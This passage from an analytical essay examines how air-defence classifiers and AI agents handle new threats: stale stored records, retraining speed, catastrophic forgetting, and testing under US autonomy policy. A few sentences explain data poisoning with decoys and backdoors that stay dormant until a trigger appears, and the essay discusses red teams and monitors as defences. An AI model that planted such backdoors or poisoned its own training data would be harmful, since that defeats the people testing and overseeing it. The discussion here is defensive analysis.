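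The evidence on how general a stored lesson should be is mixed. Wang and colleagues got better results with memories of whole runs than with rules drawn from those runs in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but their environments did not change. After the silent changes in Xu and colleagues' tests, agents' performance fell less with notes than with the full conversation, though most of the note files still contained the outdated field or value. A defender could keep the full records and write down the conditions under which each response worked.

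### The nearest record of a new weapon

In air defence, a similarity search would return the old weapon that a new one most resembles. In the earlier similarity example, one record showed a gun used against a drone flying at 50 metres per second, and the other showed an interceptor used against a cruise missile flying at 240. Suppose that both records are correct and that the drone had a propeller. A new jet drone then arrives at 120 metres per second, at the old drone's altitude of 300 metres. The same formula gives it a similarity score of 0.88 against the old drone and 0.70 against the missile, so the software suggests the gun.

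If the gun reaches 2 km and the crew needs 15 seconds to aim, the propeller drone leaves 25 seconds for firing and the jet leaves about 2. The search has found the most similar record, and the record is accurate, but the response in it relied on the propeller drone's lower speed. This problem comes from the similarity calculation, so it does not depend on language models or office software.

A check before reuse could catch this case. If the record included the condition "at least 10 seconds to fire", software could calculate the time from the current track and reject the gun. It could not check a condition that no sensor measures. If the new drone flew at the old speed but carried a heavier warhead, its track would pass the check, even though letting it come within gun range might now be too dangerous.

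The habit of not checking carries over less clearly. A conventional program makes the same checks after a thousand successes as after one. People may be more like the agents. Xu and colleagues point to experiments in which people kept using a familiar method when a simpler one was available, though they do not claim that the cause is the same. The Patriot crews that had learned to trust their software are a closer military parallel, but their problem was a wrong label, not an outdated record.

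The percentages should not be applied to real engagements, because all the experiments used office work, text tasks or simulations, and most of the changes were chosen to make the old answer wrong. A real weapon might change in ways that leave the old response effective, and intelligence reports or an unfamiliar sound might warn the crew. However, an agent can read a calendar entry and correct it, while a crew cannot call back a shot and may never learn whether it hit. Checking the result, the remedy that worked best with incomplete documentation, would therefore come too late for the first engagement and might not inform the next.

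The researchers also made these changes without trying to defeat the defender. An opponent could look for a change that the defender's checks do not cover, like the song that rose from outside the top three. It could also use an old weapon long enough to fill the log with genuine successes, then switch to a new one. Ten earlier successes left the agents of Xu and colleagues more exposed than one did, but none of these experiments included an opponent who deliberately built up such a record.

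## Retraining after the first encounter

A defender can accept that its classifier will probably misidentify a new weapon at the first encounter, and try to retrain it before the second. Unlike most checks on old records, this approach doesn't require anyone to foresee what the opponent will change, but the defender must update the classifier faster than the opponent changes its weapons. If the opponent fields a new variant every *C* days and an update takes *T* days, the classifier is out of date for a share *T*/*C* of the time. With a new variant every 90 days, the classifier is out of date two-thirds of the time if an update takes 60 days, and about 3% of the time if it takes 3 days.

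### Six steps to an update

The defender has to record the encounter (which might take 1 day), recognise that the object was new (10 days), label it (14), retrain the classifier (7), test the new version (5) and distribute it (2), for a total of 39 days. Cutting the retraining from a week to ten minutes would still leave about 32 days, so faster computing helps little if people need weeks to identify the object.

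Recognition can be slow because a closed-set classifier does not indicate when an object is new. In the earlier example with 1,000 tracks a day, the detector flagged 60% of new weapons, but about nine in ten of its alarms were false. If analysts have time to investigate one alarm in ten, each new weapon has a 6% chance of being examined, and the first one they examine is, on average, the 17th to appear. That takes about two days if ten new weapons appear each day, and about four months if one appears each week.

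Labelling an object means finding out what it was, from wreckage, intelligence or another sensor. Developers then add an output to the network, so a classifier that computed *K* logits now computes *K* + 1. Because the probabilities still add up to one, adding the new type lowers the probability of every old one, and the update can change the classifier's outputs for weapons that have not changed.

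Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*, gives an American example of delay in the early steps. Cory Siskind, head of the threat intelligence firm Base Operations, said that US troops were still logging drone sightings in spreadsheets as recently as last year. At one command, someone plotted the detections on a map and sent them to an agency, which took two months to return a slide presentation that was by then out of date. Siskind's firm sells a replacement for this process, so she has an interest in describing it as slow. She also said that the general responsible for defending North America could not tell whether drone incursions were increasing or more sensors were detecting them. A change in the records may therefore come from a change in the defender's own sensors.

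### Aegis and Project Overwatch

The two best-documented programmes are American, and almost everything public about their speed comes from Lockheed Martin, which makes both systems.

According to Lockheed Martin's *How AI is Training Radars on Emerging Drone Threats* (2026), specialists ashore analyse data from the missions of ships using Aegis, the US Navy's ship defence system, and use the results to update "weights" files. A network's weights are the numbers it adjusts during training. The company says the new files help the radar distinguish real threats from other tracks and take hours instead of weeks to prepare.

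Learning from a mission used to require updating the Aegis software itself, which took weeks or months because of certification and testing. The new files run on software that is already certified, and the company says it has automated the tests. It says processing the data takes hours and the whole process takes "days or even hours". It also plans to put the necessary computers aboard ship, which could make the learning "almost realtime". The company gives no error rates from before or after an update.

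The second programme is Project Overwatch, the flight test in which an F-35 pilot saw a learned model's identification beside the older system's. Trevithick quotes the company's press release of February 2026, which says engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters and retrained the model "within minutes". They loaded the new version for the next flight. After the SA-20 encounter in 2022, by contrast, specialists had to update the jet's data. Trevithick points out that nobody has said how long it took to get the data off the aircraft and send the update back.

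Retraining within minutes is plausible for a small network. But the public accounts leave out how many recordings the engineers used, how often the new version was wrong, whether it still recognised the old emitters and how anyone checked the tool's labels. On a test flight from a US base, the engineers may well have known which emitters were transmitting. In a war they would often have to infer this, and a tool that relied on the existing classifier could turn the classifier's mistakes into training data.

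### What a few recordings can teach

Suppose a library holds 1,000 recordings of each of ten types, and the first encounters add 20 of a new type. The new type makes up 0.2% of the training set, so the network can fail to learn it and still have a low average loss. Developers can correct this by counting each new recording 50 times. One wrong label among the 20 then does about as much harm as 50 wrong labels on a known type.

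The 20 recordings may also come from a single raid, with every weapon approaching from the same side. In Shaya's partial-library experiment, the network seldom recognised the "missing" vehicles from a very different angle. A retrained classifier could likewise recognise a repeat of the first raid but fail if the next one came from another side.

A small number of encounters also limits what a test can establish. If a classifier correctly identifies the new weapon in all of *n* independent test encounters, developers can be 95% confident that its error rate under those conditions is below

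1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 26% for 10 encounters, 14% for 20 and 5% for 59. The test encounters must be separate from the training encounters, so splitting 20 evenly leaves 10 for the test.

Allies who have already faced the weapon can supply more data. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence, an American data-labelling company, plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all, so software will probably have to do much of the labelling.

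Real combat footage shows weather, smoke and damaged equipment that simulations may leave out. But video contains no radar echoes, so it can't be used to train a radar classifier, and even a recording from an ally's radar can differ from what the defender's own radar would have picked up. The footage also reflects one war's weapons and tactics, which keep changing. An ally's recordings help most when the ally uses similar sensors and meets the new weapon first.

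### Forgetting older threats

A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so learning a new weapon type can damage its recognition of old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has a single weight *w*, and its loss is (*w* − 1)² on the old threats and (*w* − 3)² on the new weapon. The original training sets *w* to 1. Retraining on the new weapon alone moves *w* to 3, and the loss on the old threats rises from 0 to 4.

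One remedy, replay, mixes old recordings into the new training data. If old recordings have a share *r* of the total weight in training, the network minimises

r(w − 1)² + (1 − r)(w − 3)²

The minimum is at *w* = 3 − 2*r*. With equal shares, *w* is 2 and each loss is 1, so the network is only moderately good at both tasks. Penalising changes to the old weight has the same effect here. Real networks have so many weights that they can often fit both old and new types well, but where the two conflict, improving the fit to one still worsens the fit to the other.

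Another remedy is to give each group of types its own weights. In the example, the program would use a weight of 1 for the old threats and 3 for the new one, with no loss on either. But it would then have to choose a weight before it has identified the object.

Rabie and colleagues used this method in their radar pulse classifier. The classifier learns one group of types with the free part of the network, removes the less useful weights and freezes the rest. When it learns later groups, it can use some of the frozen weights but cannot change them, so it can't forget the earlier types. They tested it on two sets of simulated radar pulses and on recordings of drone remote controls, low-power devices and identical radios. The table shows the share of signals that the classifier recognised.

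| Signals | All types in one round of training | First group | Second group | Third group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated radar pulses | 85.1% | 95.2% | 86.4% | – |
| Drone remote controls | 96.9% | 99.9% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Identical radios | 71.5% | 81.4% | 72.6% | 76.8% |
| One group of each kind of transmitter | 67.4% | 100% | 90.0% | 86.0% |

Surprisingly, learning the groups one after another worked better than learning everything at once, probably because the program applies the weights for the right group before it classifies a signal and so chooses among fewer types. A defender who picks up an unknown radar does not know whether it is in the old group or the new one. The program recognises an average of 90.8% of pulses across the two radar groups. If it chose the right group 90% of the time, and the wrong group always led to a wrong answer, it would recognise about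 82%, less than the 85.1% from a single round. To match the single round, it would have to choose the right group about 94% of the time.

The network also has limited capacity. In most of the tests, the team knew the number of groups in advance and divided the capacity equally among them, but a defender would not be told how many new weapons will follow. A classifier that retains the old types may also fail to learn the new ones well. A version with a different final layer recognised 99.8% of signals from the first kind of transmitter in the mixed test, but only 41.1% from the third. The radar tests used simulated pulses and added five types at a time, so they don't show how well the method learns one new radar from a handful of recordings.

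A classifier's average score can rise after retraining even if it has become worse at recognising an old type. Suppose a classifier recognises nine old types 95% of the time and a new one never, for an average of 85.5%. After retraining, it recognises the new type 90% of the time, but one of the old types, a missile, only 45% of the time, with the other eight unchanged. The average rises to 89.5%, but an opponent with a stock of the old missile could benefit from the retraining.

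### A fast recovery in simulation

Nagamothu, Mahadev and Sai (2026), in *An Adaptive Real-Time Threat Severity Assessment System Using Machine Learning*, describe a program that assigns approaching objects to four levels of danger and retrains itself when the threats change. Its reported recovery sounds fast enough for combat. When they made all the threats fly 40% faster, an older kind of classifier that did not adapt fell to 72.1% accuracy, while theirs reached 91.2% within 200 samples. When they changed how large the threats appeared on radar, the older classifier fell to 68.3% and theirs reached 89.7%.

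The team states clearly that all of this happened in a simulator. The objects were known kinds of aircraft, drones and missiles flying faster, so this was a covariate shift, and one of the four answers was always correct. Fixed rules supplied the true danger level of every simulated object, so nobody had to determine it from wreckage. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of retraining, because the fixed classifier was not a frozen copy of the retrained network.

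The program starts retraining when its average confidence over the last 50 observations falls below 0.8. Confidence is 1 when all the probability is on one answer and 0 when it is spread evenly. In the earlier one-feature example, the strange object at *x* = 8 would score 0.92, so a stream of such objects would never trigger retraining. Even a new weapon that did confuse the network might not trigger it if the weapon appeared too rarely. If known objects score 0.95 and the new weapon 0.2, the average stays at or above 0.8 until the new weapon makes up more than a fifth of the observations.

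Nagamothu and colleagues also gave random wrong labels to 5% of their training examples. Their model's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points, while an ordinary network's fell by 8.7. The test did not cover the consistent labeling errors that a new weapon may produce.

### Testing a system that keeps changing

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that an adversary can manipulate training data both before a system enters service and when its developers retrain it. Camouflage and deception can corrupt the data without anyone breaking into a computer. For example, an adversary might fly harmless decoys that resemble its next missile, so that retraining teaches the classifier to ignore both.

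Testing on data held back from training can catch an update that makes the classifier worse in general, and the National Academies recommend it. A backdoor is harder to find because the attacker plants examples that make the model behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and nobody can test every possible trigger. The National Academies therefore also recommend monitors that watch the system in use, and red teams, groups that attack their own side's system to find its weaknesses. They add that updating a sensor's software can cause a distribution shift, so a classifier may need new tests even when its weights have not changed.

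The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) covers both weapons that select targets themselves and those that leave the selection to a person. It requires tests to confirm that a system's algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". After later changes, further tests must check that "critical safety features have not been degraded", with automated tools wherever feasible. The armed service that owns the system must also watch for changes in the system or its surroundings that call for more testing.

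Under the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, a weapon that has passed a review by senior officials needs another if its algorithms, its targets or the countermeasures it is likely to face change substantially. This seems to apply to a classifier that has just met a new weapon. But the directive exempts human-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, which probably includes much of air defence. These systems must still be tested. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review.

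The directive doesn't specify whether new weights count as a new algorithm. Lockheed Martin says the Aegis approach saves time by changing the weights without changing the certified software. But the weights largely determine what a learned classifier recognises, so updating them can completely change its behaviour even if the code stays the same. The directive also doesn't specify whether the ability to recognise an old missile is a critical safety feature.

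These rules may soon change. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) noted that the update was still pending on 24 July. The deadline passed in early September, but no version newer than the 2023 one appears to be public.

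Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would limit the risks if the new version sped up fielding and shortened testing. He warned of friendly fire, and that opponents might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause such incidents.

### How long to test

More testing is not always safer, because the old classifier keeps failing while the tests go on. Suppose each day of delay costs 2, and that releasing an untested update has an expected cost of 10 because it might make the classifier worse. If each day of testing catches half of the remaining bad updates, the expected loss after *t* days is

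2t + 10 × 0.5^t

The combined loss from corrupted data and delay is 10 with no testing, 7 after one day, 6.5 after two and 7.25 after three, so two days is best. If heavier attacks raise the loss from delay to 6 a day, the defender does best to release the update at once. An opponent who had corrupted the data could therefore follow up with a heavy raid to pressure the defender into skipping the tests that might reveal the corruption.

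Preparation can shorten the tests. Developers can hold back recordings of every known type from training and check each type separately after an update, which would reveal the old missile's fall from 95% to 45%. They can also rehearse the whole loop by removing a known missile from the library and presenting it as if it were new. They could then measure the total time and the error rate. Neither figure is public for Project Overwatch, and the error rate is not public for Aegis either. The results would probably still be better than in a real encounter, because the staff would know that an exercise was under way and could easily confirm the right label.

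A staged release limits the harm from a bad update that passes the tests. The new version can run beside the old one, as in Project Overwatch, or go to one ship before the rest of the fleet. People can then start by reviewing the cases where the two versions disagree. Units still waiting for the update remain exposed to the new weapon, so a defender under heavy attack might shorten this stage too.

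The defender can undo a harmful update by restoring the previous weights, if someone has kept them, but the classifier will once more be unable to recognise the new weapon. To remove the effect of one bad record while keeping the rest of the update, developers usually have to retrain without that record. They can do this only if they know which records were used to train each version.

Each record should therefore list its source, including the sensor, the software version, who assigned the label and on what evidence. If a raid turns out to have been a deception, developers can then find every record that came from it. They could also give more weight to a label based on wreckage than to one from the old classifier.

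An expiry date is useful too, but it should prompt a new check instead of automatic deletion. In Ren and Zhang's experiments with changing phone data, deleting records after a fixed time worked less well than checking whether their facts still held. Parts of an engagement record also go out of date at different rates. The radar signature of a propeller drone remains useful as long as the opponent might still fly one, but the advice to use a gun against slow, low objects may need checking as soon as a jet version appears.
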